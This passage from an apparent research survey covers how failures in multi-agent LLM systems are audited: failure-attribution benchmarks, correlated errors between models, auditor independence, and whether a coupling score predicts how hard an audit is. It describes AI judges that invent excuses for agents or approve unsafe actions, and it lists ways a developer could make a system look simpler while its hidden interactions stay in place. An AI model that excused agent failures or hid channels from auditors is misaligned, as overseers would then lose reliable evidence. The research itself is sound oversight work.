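The labels are uncertain too. Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems*, had three experts independently examine 289 failed runs and mark every step they thought helped cause the failure. Of the steps that at least one expert marked, only 16.2% were marked by all three, and 56.1% were marked by only one. In one illustration, an analyst who expects agents to start with a web search blames an early attempt to solve the task with code, while another analyst accepts that attempt and blames a later step.

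The researchers attribute this ambiguity to complex dependencies between agents. But they did not measure those dependencies or have the experts label comparable single-agent runs. Open-ended tasks can have several good solutions no matter how many agents work on them, so the experts' disagreement may have little to do with coupling.

They also argue that benchmarks with one correct answer understate what language models can do, because a model can lose credit for naming a step that another expert would have chosen. They therefore ranked steps by how many experts had marked them, and compared this ranking with one built from a model's repeated answers. On a scale where 1 is the best possible score, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 0.44 on hand-designed systems, compared with 0.13 for random rankings, and 0.79 on automatically assembled ones, compared with 0.31. This is good evidence that the models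 find relevant steps, but a ranking score gives partial credit and does not show how often a model's first choice was right.

The study also measured human effort, which is rare. Each expert needed about 31 minutes per run of the hand-designed system, where runs averaged 33 steps, and about 14 minutes per run of the automatically assembled systems, where runs averaged 8. That is just under a minute per step for the longer runs and almost two for the shorter ones. The number of steps alone is therefore a poor guide to how long an audit takes, although the study can't show whether the systems' structure explains the rest of the difference.

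### What complete traces add

The Who&When benchmark records what each agent produced but not everything it received. For example, a trace may include a writing agent's draft but not show which instructions and earlier messages the agent received. Chen and colleagues estimate that missing inputs prevent reliable attribution in at least 21% of the benchmark's cases.

TraceElephant is a benchmark of 220 failed runs from three systems. Its traces include each component's inputs, outputs, and tool use, along with metadata about the system's design and configuration. The main automated auditor is an agent that can search the trace and look up fields. It receives the correct answer to the task unless otherwise stated.

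| Evidence available to the auditor | Correct component | Correct step |
|---|---|---|
| Complete trace | 66% | 30% |
| Without metadata | 57% | 23% |
| Without inputs | 56% | 19% |
| Outputs only | 54% | 17% |

With complete traces, the auditor's accuracy was 65.9% for components and 30.3% for steps, relative gains of 22% and 76% over outputs only. When the auditor could also rerun the system from a suspect step, accuracy was 66.7% for components and 33.3% for steps. When it had complete traces but not the correct answer to the task, accuracy fell to 59.1% and 26.1%.

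Inputs are especially useful for finding the step responsible for a failure because they show what each component could have relied on, whereas a list of outputs shows only the order in which components acted. Recording inputs therefore partly records the coupling itself. But a complete input does not show which part of it affected the component's behaviour, and the auditor still missed the correct step in about 70% of failures.

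### Three systems with similar scores

TraceElephant also allows a rough comparison between systems. Besides CaptainAgent and Magentic-One, it includes SWE-Agent, in which a single agent repairs software. Chen and colleagues treat SWE-Agent's separate functions for planning, coordination and tool use as components. The last column of the table shows results for a simpler auditor, a language model that reads the trace one step at a time and judges whether each step is the error.

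| System | Failed runs | Component, main auditor | Step, main auditor | Step, simpler auditor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CaptainAgent | 85 | 67.1% | 30.6% | 22.4% |
| Magentic-One | 91 | 67.0% | 30.8% | 20.9% |
| SWE-Agent | 44 | 63.6% | 29.6% | 6.8% |

The main auditor did about as well at finding the decisive step in SWE-Agent, the single-agent system, as in the two teams. The simpler auditor did much worse on SWE-Agent than on the teams. If coupling between agents were the main obstacle, both auditors should have done better on SWE-Agent.

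But the comparison is weak. The two teams answered general questions and SWE-Agent repaired code, so the tasks differed as well as the structure. With only 44 failures, SWE-Agent's true step accuracy could plausibly be anywhere from about 18% to 44%. Nobody measured coupling in any of the three systems, and the components of a single-agent system may depend on one another more strongly than separate agents do, because they share a context and work on the same files.

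The time between a mistake and its visible effects may matter more than the number of agents. In Magentic-One, the auditor found the correct step in 8% of failures that began in the first third of the run, 19% in the middle third and 52% in the last. Chen and colleagues suggest that a bad initial plan may become visible only after long exploration and replanning, while a late mistake often leaves an obvious inconsistency nearby. This resembles the older finding that developers had trouble tracing faults in C++ when a failure appeared far from its cause. However, accuracy in the other two systems was fairly stable wherever in the run the failure began.

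### Topology and the kind of failure

MAScope, Liu and colleagues' tool for recovering agents' connections from their messages, also uses those connections to diagnose failures. It predicts which of 14 types of failure occurred, such as ignoring another agent's input or checking a result incorrectly. It does not identify the component or step responsible.

The main corpus has 851 traces from three topologies. In layered systems, where agents pass work forward, information tended to get lost between agents. In centralized systems, where a hub directs the other agents, checking failures were unusually common. Agents with a shared message pool tended to depart from the specification or contradict earlier work. The association between topology and failure type was statistically significant (*p* = 1.2 × 10⁻⁷⁰), but the usual test assumes independent observations, and one trace can have several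 types of failure.

A larger problem is that each topology in this corpus comes from a single framework. The layered traces are from ChatDev, the centralized ones from Magentic-One, and the shared-pool traces from MetaGPT. The differences in failure type could therefore come from the frameworks' prompts, tasks or models. Liu and colleagues also built 408 controlled traces in one codebase, 102 for each of four topologies, and report broadly consistent patterns. But they inserted faults into most of these runs, so the types of failure partly reflect their choice of faults.

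They then tested whether knowing the topology helps a language model classify failures. They measured performance by the F1 score, averaged over the 14 failure types. F1 penalizes both missed failures and false alarms, and a perfect classifier would score 1.

| Traces | Model | Trace only | Trace and topology information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main corpus | gpt-mini | 0.173 | 0.350 |
| Main corpus | gpt-5.4 | 0.372 | 0.399 |
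| Inserted faults, several frameworks | gpt-mini | 0.304 | 0.321 |
| Inserted faults, several frameworks | gpt-5.4 | 0.320 | 0.356 |

The smaller model's score doubled on the main corpus. Liu and colleagues think the larger model gained less because it can infer more of the structure from the trace alone. But besides the topology, the added information includes a description of typical failures and the rate at which each failure type occurred under the same topology in an earlier set of 400 traces. A model could use those rates to guess that a trace with a message pool has the faults MetaGPT usually has, without reasoning about the pool. The smaller model gained much less on inserted faults than on the main corpus, which fits this explanation, but the larger model gained slightly more.

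Such patterns can transfer poorly. In another test, a conventional classifier trained on features of the topology and the trace scored 0.490 on familiar frameworks and 0.226 on a framework that was not in its training data. Because each framework had its own topology, the test cannot separate the effect of a new structure from that of a new style of log. Either would be a problem for a company applying a published coupling threshold to its own agents.

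### Recovering the connections

MAScope's recovery of topology is more directly relevant to the claim that shared memory makes systems harder to audit, because an auditor who cannot work out how agents were connected will have trouble tracing an error from one to another.

| Topology | Recovered in controlled traces | Recovered in the main corpus |
|---|---|---|
| Layered | 87.3% | 82.4% (ChatDev) |
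| Centralized | 89.2% | 97.0% (Magentic-One) |
| Decentralized | 72.5% | No traces |
| Shared message pool | 56.9% | 99.3% (MetaGPT) |

The shared pool was the easiest topology to recognize in the main corpus but the hardest in the controlled traces, which used one log format and neutral agent names for every topology and so removed the clues that a familiar framework provides. The two tests used different language models, so their percentages are not strictly comparable, but a small repeat of the controlled test with the other model gave almost the same overall result.

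The controlled result supports the concern about version B's notepad, because a shared pool is hard to reconstruct when the log does not identify the communication style. The MetaGPT result suggests that clear records can remove most of this difficulty. Neither result shows whether an auditor who has reconstructed the pool can find the message that caused a failure.

Propagation cost would not predict these differences well. If messages can travel both ways between a hub and its workers, every agent can reach every other in the centralized, decentralized and shared-pool designs, so all three score 1.00. But their recovery rates in the controlled traces range from 56.9% to 89.2%.

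### Following the error through the trace

Several recent methods build a dependence graph from the trace and use it to search for the cause of a failure. EMFA, by Liao and colleagues, starts at the step where the failure becomes visible, which for the kettle letter might be the mailed reply. It follows the information backwards through the checker, the writer and the components that supplied them. It then works forwards and marks where an error entered, changed, spread or disappeared.

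EMFA also searches for loops in which agents repeat the same unsuccessful actions. The two searches together produce at most four candidate steps, and a language model judges which correction would have made the run succeed. EMFA does not rerun the system to confirm this.

The table gives step accuracy on Who&When for EMFA and other approaches.

| Approach | CaptainAgent runs | Hand-designed systems |
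|---|---|---|
| Random guess | 19.1% | 4.2% |
| Whole trace in one prompt | 15.9% | 5.2% |
| DCFA, average over six models | 44.8% | 20.7% |
| EMFA with GPT-4o | 50.0% | 32.8% |

EMFA's lead over DCFA is more impressive because EMFA, unlike DCFA, does not receive the correct answer to the task. EMFA scores 66.7% and 74.1% at identifying the responsible agent.

Raw accuracy can mislead when runs differ in length. EMFA is right more often on the CaptainAgent runs than on the longer runs, but the CaptainAgent runs have fewer steps to choose from, so random guessing is also right more often. EMFA's accuracy is about 2.6 times that of guessing on the CaptainAgent runs and almost 8 times on the longer ones.

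To test whether tracing errors helps, Liao and colleagues replaced both searches with a language model that picked candidates directly, and kept the final check the same. Step accuracy fell from 50.0% to 29.4% on the CaptainAgent runs and from 32.8% to 19.0% on the others. Information about dependence therefore seems to help an auditor find the cause of a failure. This doesn't imply that weaker dependence would make the cause easier to find.

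The graph can also omit important dependencies. DCFA adds an arrow only if a language model classifies the earlier step as both necessary and sufficient for the later one. Taken literally, this rule would leave out redundant and synergistic influence. If the writer receives the same expired terms from the retriever and the notepad, neither source is necessary, because the other would have been enough. If a mistake arises only from two messages in combination, neither message is sufficient by itself.

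These methods take more computation than a single prompt. Wang and colleagues estimate that DCFA takes about 300 seconds and 32,000 tokens per trace, compared with 15 seconds and 6,000 tokens for one prompt that contains the whole trace. Average accuracy over the two groups of runs rises from 12.3% to 32.7%. A study of oversight effort would have to measure time and computation as well as accuracy.

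### Better auditors on the same systems

Newer language models have raised the scores without any special method. *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) prompted recent models directly on Who&When. GPT-5.6 Terra found the correct step in 52.4% of CaptainAgent runs, and Claude Opus 4.8 did so in 39.3% of runs from hand-designed systems. These scores are slightly higher than EMFA's with the much older GPT-4o. But they appear to come from only 63 CaptainAgent runs and 28 runs from hand-designed systems, so one run in the smaller set changes its score by more than three percentage points.

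The systems in the benchmark did not become less coupled between 2025 and 2026, so the improvement reflects better auditors. Any relationship between coupling and attribution accuracy could change in the same way when a new model comes out.

Zheng and colleagues also found that models may contain more information about the cause of a failure than their answers include. They trained a linear probe, a simple classifier that takes a model's internal activity as input, to identify the failing step. On CaptainAgent runs, the probe was right 47.6% of the time for the 7-billion-parameter version of Qwen 2.5, compared with 14.3% for the best of three prompting methods on the same model. Unlike the prompting methods, the probe was trained on labelled examples from the benchmark, so it may have learned where errors usually occur as well as how to recognize them.

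The researchers' explanation is that two groups of attention heads inside the auditor may be only weakly coupled. One group focuses on the failing step, and the other helps write the answer. When the researchers added a signal from the first group to the second, this model's accuracy rose to 30.2%, so stronger coupling between parts of the auditor apparently improved the audit.

Other work tries to obtain more or better training data. The 2026 paper *Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?* proposes a method that needs no labels for individual steps, which are expensive and often ambiguous. *AgenTracer* creates labels automatically, by inserting faults and by replaying failed runs with changes, and trains a small model on them. Liao and colleagues list AgenTracer's step accuracy on Who&When as 37.3% for CaptainAgent runs and 20.7% for the others.

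*Who&When Pro* (Liu, Xi and colleagues, 2026) applies fault insertion on a much larger scale, with 12,326 failed runs based on 26 existing benchmarks. The researchers replay the beginning of a successful run exactly, then introduce a fault at a chosen step. They know where they put the fault, which avoids much of the disagreement between experts. However, this method favours failures with one clear origin. The image-captioning system's blender error, to which three components contributed, would be difficult to reproduce by changing one step.

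Broader questions of blame are easier to answer reliably. *Verifying the Verifiers* examines only whether a failed coding run was the fault of the agent or of a defective task. Agreement among human annotators was 0.929, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. An automated judge that could run code and tests reached 0.833. Weaker models consistently blamed the task too often and invented plausible excuses for the agent. An auditor's bias could therefore be mistaken for a property of the system being audited.

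### The comparison nobody has reported

None of these studies reports how attribution accuracy varies with a coupling score. TraceElephant reports accuracy for three systems but doesn't measure their coupling. MAScope identifies topologies but predicts the kind of failure, not its location. The experiments with complete traces vary the records for the same systems, but a test of coupling would need to vary the coupling while keeping the records equally complete.

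EMFA and DCFA come close in one respect, because they build a dependence graph for each failed run. Their developers could calculate each graph's density or propagation cost and check whether attribution fails more often on the denser ones. But a language model draws these graphs while trying to explain the failure. If it misinterprets a run, it may both draw too many arrows and identify the wrong step as the cause. A correlation between density and failed attribution would then reflect the model's errors more than the system's coupling.

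## When low measured coupling does not mean easy auditing

Suppose someone drew those graphs without error and found a system with low coupling. To conclude that the system is easy to audit, they would still need four premises:

1. The measured graph contains the dependences that matter.
2. More dependence gives an auditor more to examine.
3. Audit effort follows coupling more closely than it follows the system's size or the quality of its records.
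4. The relationship survives once developers start trying to improve the score.

### Dependences outside the graph

Components usually affect one another through channels that engineers built, so an analyst who lists all of those channels should miss few interactions. Software research gives this premise some support, since graphs that Sturtevant drew from code alone predicted which files would need the most bug fixes.

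But components can also fail together because they share a substrate, which is the term Ghanem and Al-Bander (2026) use in *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* for the models, training data, tools, safety filters and hosting that a system depends on and whose failures it inherits. Suppose version A's writer and checker each judge whether the damage a customer describes was accidental, and each is wrong on 10% of letters. If their errors are independent, both are wrong on 1% of letters, but if they run on the same model, both might be wrong on 6%.

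Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give the formula that connects these figures:

share of cases where both are wrong = p₁p₂ + ρ × √(p₁(1 − p₁) × p₂(1 − p₂))

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two error rates, and ρ is the correlation between the errors. For the writer and checker, 0.06 = 0.01 + 0.09ρ, so ρ is 0.56.

| | Independent errors | Shared model |
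|---|---|---|
| Letters on which both are wrong | 1% | 6% |
| Share of the writer's errors that the checker catches | 90% | 40% |
| Correlation between errors | 0 | 0.56 |
| Propagation cost of version A | 0.60 | 0.60 |

An auditor who tested the two components separately would find that each is right 90% of the time, and might expect one wrong decision in a hundred to reach customers. The actual rate would be six in a hundred, and the connections between the components would not explain the difference.

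*QED* (2026) reports this problem in a system that writes mathematical proofs. At first, the same model wrote and verified the proofs, in separate calls so that the verifier did not see the writer's reasoning. The verifier still often missed subtle flaws. This is an observation from development, not a controlled measurement.

An analyst can add the shared model to the graph, with arrows to the writer and the checker. Version A's propagation cost then falls from 0.60 to 0.53 (19 of 36 cells), because the model depends on nothing else in the system. The score is meaningful only if the analyst includes the models in every system being compared. If the writer and the checker each had a separate model, the propagation cost would be 0.45 (22 of 49 cells), so the version with the shared model would correctly score higher. But that graph has no link between the separate models, which are often not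 independent in practice.

### How often different models make the same mistake

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared the answers of 71 models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong answers at random. Models from the same company agreed more often, and so did more accurate models, even from different companies. One pair from different companies gave the same answer on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, but Kim and colleagues found no public statement of a connection. An auditor may therefore be unable to learn from documents that two components have a common origin.

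The overlap was larger still on questions about Colombian law. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that models that answered wrongly chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model.

Choosing models from different families offers limited protection against shared errors. Gorbett and colleagues tested 15 models from five families on true and false claims, using linear probes to classify each claim as true or false from a model's internal activity. With one type of probe, the average error correlation was 0.36 for pairs from the same family and 0.26 for pairs from different families. But the share of false claims classified as true for both models fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%, and with another type of probe it rose slightly.

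If the writer and checker each err on 10% of letters, the formula gives joint errors on 4.2% of letters at a correlation of 0.36 and 3.3% at 0.26. But if the new checker has the lower correlation and errs on 15% of letters, joint errors come to 4.3%, so replacing the checker has not reduced them.

Larger panels have the same problem. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven families judge how pairs of sentences relate in meaning, and compared their verdicts with the majority view of 100 people. He estimated the number of independent votes the panel was worth:

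effective votes = *k* ÷ (1 + (*k* − 1) × average correlation)

Nine judges with an average correlation of 0.391 are equivalent to 2.2 independent judges. All nine were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 items, whereas independent judges would be expected to all fail on fewer than one. Even unanimous verdicts were right only 90.9% of the time.

An average of pairwise correlations can also hide how often all components fail together. Suppose three components each err half the time, and every pair's errors are independent. All three fail together on a quarter of cases if the number that err is always odd, but never if it is always even. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) proves this in general and tests it on 67 models. All of them missed the same 17 of 330 mathematics problems, or 5.2%, more than twice the share that their pairwise correlations predicted. Some of these shared misses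 may come from errors in the answer key, which would make every model appear wrong at once.

Components can share data as well as models. *Engineering Reliable Commit Gates for Agentic AI* (Zheng, Li and colleagues, 2026) simulated agents that propose actions such as changing a database. In one scenario, someone revoked approval for the change, but the agent's copy of the data still showed the approval. Two different models checked each proposal, and it went ahead only if both approved. They approved 62.9% of unsafe proposals when both read from the same outdated source, and 22.9% when one read from an independent source. Changing the source had a much larger effect than changing the model (40.9 percentage points on average, compared with 11.3). However, the checkers were small models, and the effect did not reappear in a test on financial documents.

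The premise can still hold if analysts report error correlation alongside coupling, but measuring that correlation usually requires known answers. Gorbett and colleagues offer a partial solution when the answers are unknown. They present each model with a claim and its opposite, for example that 61 is less than 72 and that 61 is more than 72. If two models each accept both claims, they share at least one error, whichever claim is true. Counting such cases gives a minimum for the shared error rate. The count misses cases where both models accept the false claim and reject the true one, because these look the same as cases where both are right.

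### The auditor's own independence

A graph of the audited system also leaves out the auditor, who may depend on the same substrate as the system. If an AI auditor runs on the model that wrote the letters, it may judge the damage to the kettle the same way the writer did. Ghanem and Al-Bander therefore propose grading an audit's independence from 0 to 3 on three scales.

| Grade | Principal: who controls the auditor | Substrate: what auditor and system share | Evidence: who could alter it undetected |
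|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | The system or its operators review themselves | The same model version, prompts, tools and hosting | The agent, because the evidence is its own account |
| 1 | A second team in the same organization | Tools, safety filters or hosting, but not the model version | The operator or the provider, who control the logs |
| 2 | A separate organization that the audited company pays | At most a cloud host | Only someone who fabricates a record before signing it |
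| 3 | A party that someone else appoints and pays, with enforceable access | No trained component, and a separate route to the data | Only someone who compromises the hardware that certifies the record |

The overall grade is the lowest of the three grades. If a developer does not disclose which models and tools it uses, the substrate grade cannot exceed 1. A regulator's auditor who runs the audited company's model on the agent's own account of events would get a 0 overall.

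To show what the grades might mean in practice, Ghanem and Al-Bander model audits of an agent that checks invoices. In one configuration, an internal team uses a second agent from the same model family and reads the provider's logs. They assume that 90% of the first agent's misses come from causes that the second agent shares, and that the team reports 60% of what it finds. Under these assumptions, the audit reports only 5.9% of the missed faults that leave a trace in the logs and none of the faults that require tamper-evident records. These results are calculated from assumed values, not measured, and the 5.9% varies from 2.0% to 15.7% under other reasonable assumptions.

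The model also suggests that independence from the company is not enough. An outside firm that uses the audited company's model family reports 8.9% of faults in the worst-covered category, even with tamper-evident records. An internal team with different models, a fixed set of matching rules and the best evidence reports 51.6%. But that team's overall grade is 1, and other audits with that grade report nothing in their worst category, so a reader needs all three grades to tell such audits apart.

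Adding auditors that share an AI model may help very little. If the writer and checker are both wrong on 6% of letters, the same type of statistical model implies that at least 5.8% would remain wrong however many checkers the company added. This assumes that every copy of the AI model fails on some of the same letters. As Chen's result suggests, pairwise correlations cannot confirm this assumption. Ghanem and Al-Bander show that another statistical model with the same correlations has no such minimum.

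### Does more dependence mean more to examine?

The argument for this premise is that each added channel adds another route by which a mistake could spread and increases the number of groups of linked subsystems that could be jointly responsible for it.

Auditing can be easy even when coupling is high. If the same information is in two places, an auditor can read either one. Or suppose six components each keep a complete log of the messages they send and receive. If five of them communicate only through the sixth, that hub's log contains every message. The auditor needs at least three logs if the components form a one-way chain, and five if they all exchange messages directly. Propagation cost, a coupling measure, is 0.58 for the chain and 1.00 for both the hub and the fully connected design, even though those two require the fewest and the most logs.

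A system with fewer channels between its subsystems can also produce more errors for an auditor to explain. In *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, agents that exchanged no messages amplified errors the most.

A defender of the premise can reply that reading every message is only part of an audit. If the hub combines five reports into a summary, its log may not show which report led to which sentence. If the hub itself caused the failure, auditors also need outside evidence to confirm its log. The hub makes an audit easier when it passes messages on unchanged and someone else protects the log. The graph does not record whether either condition holds.

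### Tight coupling and interactive complexity

In research on industrial accidents, "coupling" has a different meaning and is distinct from complexity. After the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, the sociologist Charles Perrow argued in *Normal Accidents* (1984) that serious accidents are inevitable in systems with both interactive complexity and tight coupling.

Interactive complexity means components can affect one another outside the normal sequence of work, often in ways that operators do not expect. The essay *When Accidents Are Normal* quotes a passage from the book in which tight coupling means "no slack or buffer or give between two items". A dam is tightly coupled but fairly simple, because a failure spreads quickly along a predictable path. A university is complex but loosely coupled. Its departments interact in unexpected ways, but there is usually time to replace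 an absent teacher or reverse a bad decision.

Slack matters more to an operator who has to stop a fault from spreading than to an auditor who arrives the next day. Version A is tightly coupled in Perrow's sense if it mails each reply a second after the checker approves it, but an auditor can still follow its five steps in order. Version B would be harder to audit even if its components had plenty of slack, such as a day's wait between steps, because any note may have influenced any decision. Perrow's theory therefore suggests that interactive complexity is the greater obstacle to an audit. Propagation cost is closer to a measure of complexity than of tight coupling, although it counts expected and unexpected routes alike.

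Reducing a system's coupling can increase its complexity, and vice versa. *Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures* (Williams and Yampolskiy, 2021) explains that decentralizing an organization loosens its coupling but makes it more complex, while centralizing it does the opposite. If this also holds for AI agents, replacing an orchestrator with a group of peer agents could loosen the coupling but make failures harder to understand.

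Researchers who studied "high-reliability organizations" responded to Perrow's theory. Todd La Porte, Karlene Roberts and others examined air traffic control, aircraft carriers and similar operations that seemed complex and tightly coupled but had few accidents. They credited technical expertise, a high priority on safety, close attention to small problems and a habit of learning from them. If the same holds for AI, a company with a good auditing culture might manage a densely connected system well.

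*Moving Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* (Leveson, Dulac and colleagues, 2009) criticizes both normal accident theory and high reliability theory for defining coupling too vaguely. Perrow's classification places aircraft and nuclear weapons among the riskiest systems, but commercial flights rarely crash and no nuclear weapon has detonated by accident. Mining and oil refining rank lower but have had many accidents. Perrow acknowledged that he might have inferred some systems' coupling from how often they had accidents, which would make the argument circular. A study of auditability would have the same flaw if researchers called a system tightly coupled because its failures had been hard to explain.

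Leveson and colleagues also reject air traffic control, a main example on the other side, as evidence that good organization can overcome tight coupling. Engineers deliberately made the system loosely coupled by dividing the airspace into sectors, limiting what passes between them and keeping aircraft far apart. If anything, its safety record shows that designers can loosen coupling and benefit from it.

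Williams and Yampolskiy apply both theories to AI. They argue that as AI components become more complex and take on broader roles, operators understand the whole system less well, and accidents of Perrow's type become more likely. They found some malicious intent in only eight of 92 incidents in a public database of AI failures. This suggests that most AI failures are accidents, but many could come from a single faulty component, without any unexpected interaction between components.

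They also describe an attempt to reconcile the two theories through "practical drift", in which people gradually stop following written procedures because shortcuts are more efficient. The organization works well until an emergency requires close coordination that its members no longer practise. Drift would also affect a coupling score if an analyst draws the graph from design documents, because those documents may no longer match how the system operates.

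### Coupling against size and records

In Perrow's account of Three Mile Island, two pressure gauges gave conflicting readings, which added to the operators' confusion. Poor records can confuse an auditor in the same way, no matter how the components are connected. It is therefore a strong assumption that audit effort is more closely related to coupling than to size or record quality.

The best support for using coupling as an indicator of auditability is Sturtevant's finding that a file's position in the dependency network predicted bug fixes even after controlling for file length. But this finding concerns repairs rather than audits, and in one of El Emam and colleagues' studies the effect of coupling disappeared once they controlled for size.

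The evidence on size and records is more direct than the evidence on coupling. In the studies of failed runs, experts spent more time on longer runs, although the longer runs also came from different kinds of system. Fuller records of the same failures made an automated auditor much better at finding the responsible step. No comparable experiment has varied the coupling while keeping the records the same.

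Ghanem and Al-Bander's model of the invoice audit illustrates how poor records can limit an audit even when its other features improve. In the model, two of the four categories of fault leave no usable evidence in logs that the provider can alter. If an audit starts at grade 1 on every scale, raising the auditor's independence or changing its models does not improve detection in those categories, but raising the evidence grade to 3 increases the detection rate in the worst category by 17.4 percentage points. This result follows from how they built the model, but the point about records is sound because an auditor cannot examine a record that does not exist.

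Protecting a record from alteration does not make it complete either. Ghanem and Al-Bander describe a company that monitors 3,413 public web addresses. The company had to exclude 82 of them because its tool might have read only part of the page, and in 74 of those cases the tool had stopped exactly at its size limit. A signature on such a record would be valid, but the record would describe only the beginning of the page. Ghanem and Al-Bander therefore want each important record to state whether the observation finished, what it covered and what it left out.

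Whether coupling, record quality or trace length matters most to the difficulty of an audit depends on how much each one varies among the systems being compared. If a company logs all its agents in the same way and gives them tasks of similar length, record quality and trace length cannot explain why some audits take longer, but coupling might. In a comparison across companies with very different logs, record quality would probably matter more. Coupling may also affect the other two factors, because agents that exchange more messages produce longer traces and have more to record.

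### When the score becomes a target

If customers or regulators reward low coupling, developers will try to lower the score, which can lead to real improvement. Mozilla's developers made their browser more modular to help outside contributors, and the designers of air traffic control loosened its coupling to make flying safer. But both groups wanted the benefits that weak coupling was supposed to bring, rather than a lower score.

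Loose coupling often makes a system less efficient, as Leveson and colleagues point out, so a developer under pressure may prefer to keep the interactions and change how they appear in the graph. There are several ways to lower the measured propagation cost by doing this.

| Change to the design | Score before | Score after | Effect on the audit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add five idle, unconnected components to version B | 1.00 | 0.30 | The notepad works as before |
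| In a system of twenty, merge ten components that all depend on one another (the other ten are unconnected) | 0.28 | 0.09 | The same interactions continue inside one component |
| Move version B's notepad into a customer database that the graph omits | 1.00 | 0.60 | The same notes travel through a channel that nobody measures |

Idle components lower propagation cost because they add many empty cells to the table. Merging components removes a dense block of filled cells and may make the audit harder, because messages between the merged components may no longer appear in the trace. If the developer of version A merged the writer and the checker, for example, the log might keep only the corrected draft and lose the original mistake. This would cut the number of arrows from five to four but raise propagation cost from 0.60 to 0.63, so which change helps the developer depends on which score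 they have to improve.

An engineer acting in good faith might move the notepad into the database for convenience, see the score improve and conclude that the system had become simpler.

These examples are calculations, not observations of companies. The closest experimental evidence comes from Golechha and colleagues, who rewarded neural networks for modularity. The networks became more modular, but without the expected gains in interpretability.

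Formal AI risk assessments can also produce a lower score when the actual risk has not fallen. A 2026 British government toolkit treats independent testing and logging as ways to reduce risk. Ghanem and Al-Bander note that a team could record both as done and lower its risk score even if the testers used the same model family and the operator could still rewrite the logs.

A regulator could make the score harder to manipulate by defining what counts as a component, requiring the graph to include databases and shared models, and reporting the number of components next to the score. Tests that change one component's output and observe the others would detect the notepad wherever the developer put it, as long as the developer did not know in advance which changes would be made.

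Merging would remain a difficult case because it is sometimes good design, such as when the merged elements are closely related. Hiding ten entangled agents inside one component can improve the score as much as combining two halves of a single task. To distinguish these cases, the regulator would have to look inside the merged component and check whether its parts serve one purpose.

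## How a coupling indicator could be validated

Even if nobody manipulates a coupling score, customers and regulators need evidence that it works before they use it to judge a system. Psychologists have a similar problem with tests of traits such as intelligence, and distinguish three kinds of validity. Construct validity means the coupling score measures dependence rather than something else, such as how much the components write. Predictive validity means the score predicts the outcome of an audit. Incremental validity means it improves on predictions from simpler measurements, such as the number of components, the length of the trace and the completeness of the log.

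A score can have the first two but lack the third. For example, in El Emam and colleagues' study of a telecommunications framework, the class-coupling metric CBO added almost nothing to a count of lines of code.

### Does the score measure dependence?

One test of construct validity is to change a system in a known way and see whether the score responds correctly. Cutting a component's only channel should lower the score, while renaming the agents should not change it. *ForestBench* (2026), which reduces a trace to a graph and compares it with reference graphs, passes the renaming test because it matches agents by role. It also always computes the same result for the same graph. However, two analysts may draw different graphs from the same trace, so this step still needs to be checked.

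Scores that rely on a language model's judgement need further checks. Liu and colleagues tested ValueFlow's susceptibility measure by repeating it with new questions and with a different model as judge, and they estimated its uncertainty by resampling. The ranking of values from most to least susceptible held up. They still present the scores as comparisons within one test procedure, not as fixed properties of a model.

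Human judgement can also serve as a standard. *Diversity Collapse in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) compares three measures of the diversity of agents' ideas with the opinions of five experts, and finds agreement of 81% to 87%. This would work less well for coupling, because it is harder for people to see whether one agent's message changed another's answer than to see whether two ideas differ. Intervention is a better standard. Researchers could replace the messages on each channel and check whether systems with higher coupling scores react more strongly.

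### Building systems that differ only in wiring

To test whether coupling predicts auditability, researchers could build many versions of the letter-answering system in six software frameworks, keeping the same five roles, models, tasks and log format and changing only the connections between components. Liu and colleagues did this on a small scale for MAScope's controlled traces, with four topologies in one codebase.

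Each version needs its own arrangement of arrows. If the researchers built the same 12 arrangements in every framework, a score based on structure would take at most 12 values, however many versions they built. Kim and colleagues' comparison of agent architectures has this weakness, because its 260 configurations share only five sets of coordination measurements.

An experiment that changes the connections between components can easily change something else too. *Traceability and Accountability in Role-Specialized Multi-Agent LLM Pipelines* (Barrak, 2025) tested a planner, an executor and a critic on multiple-choice questions. With GPT-4o in all three roles, structured handoffs raised accuracy on one benchmark from 57.4% to 77.2%. But the critic in the structured version reads the planner's answer as well as the executor's, while each stage of the simple version receives only the current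 answer. This extra connection may explain part of the gain. Adding a connection also gives a component more text to read, so a careful study might send filler of the same length through the unused connections.

This matched design cannot establish incremental validity, because the number of components and the completeness of the log do not vary. To vary them, the researchers would need to add larger systems and delete fields from copies of some logs. The second step requires no new runs.

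### Planting faults

In *When Agentic Executions Fail*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) provide a template for planting faults. They run each of five systems on five inputs, once with each of ten fault types and once without a fault, which gives 275 traces. They remove every marker that would reveal the fault, pair each faulty run with a fault-free run on the same input, and check that the fault left a signal in the trace. Some signals are still weak. For example, a planted 15-second delay between agents changed the measured time by between −3 and +26 seconds, because the time the receiving agent spent on its own work varied.

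Some planted faults never take effect because the run ends before reaching the chosen step. *When Messages Go Wrong* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) excludes these faults from its analysis of lost, delayed and damaged messages. A coupling study should report how many faults it excluded for each wiring, since a wiring whose runs often end early will have more of its faults excluded.

Wiring also affects which faults lead to failure. In the tests by Zhou and colleagues, a flat arrangement of agents completed 53.0% of tasks despite communication faults, compared with 3.3% for a sequential arrangement and 3.2% for a hierarchical one. Auditors who received only failed runs would therefore see nearly all the faults planted in the sequential system but fewer than half of those in the flat one. The faults they saw in the flat system might be unusually hard or easy to trace. To avoid this bias,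 auditors should receive every run with a planted fault, whether or not it failed, mixed with fault-free runs.

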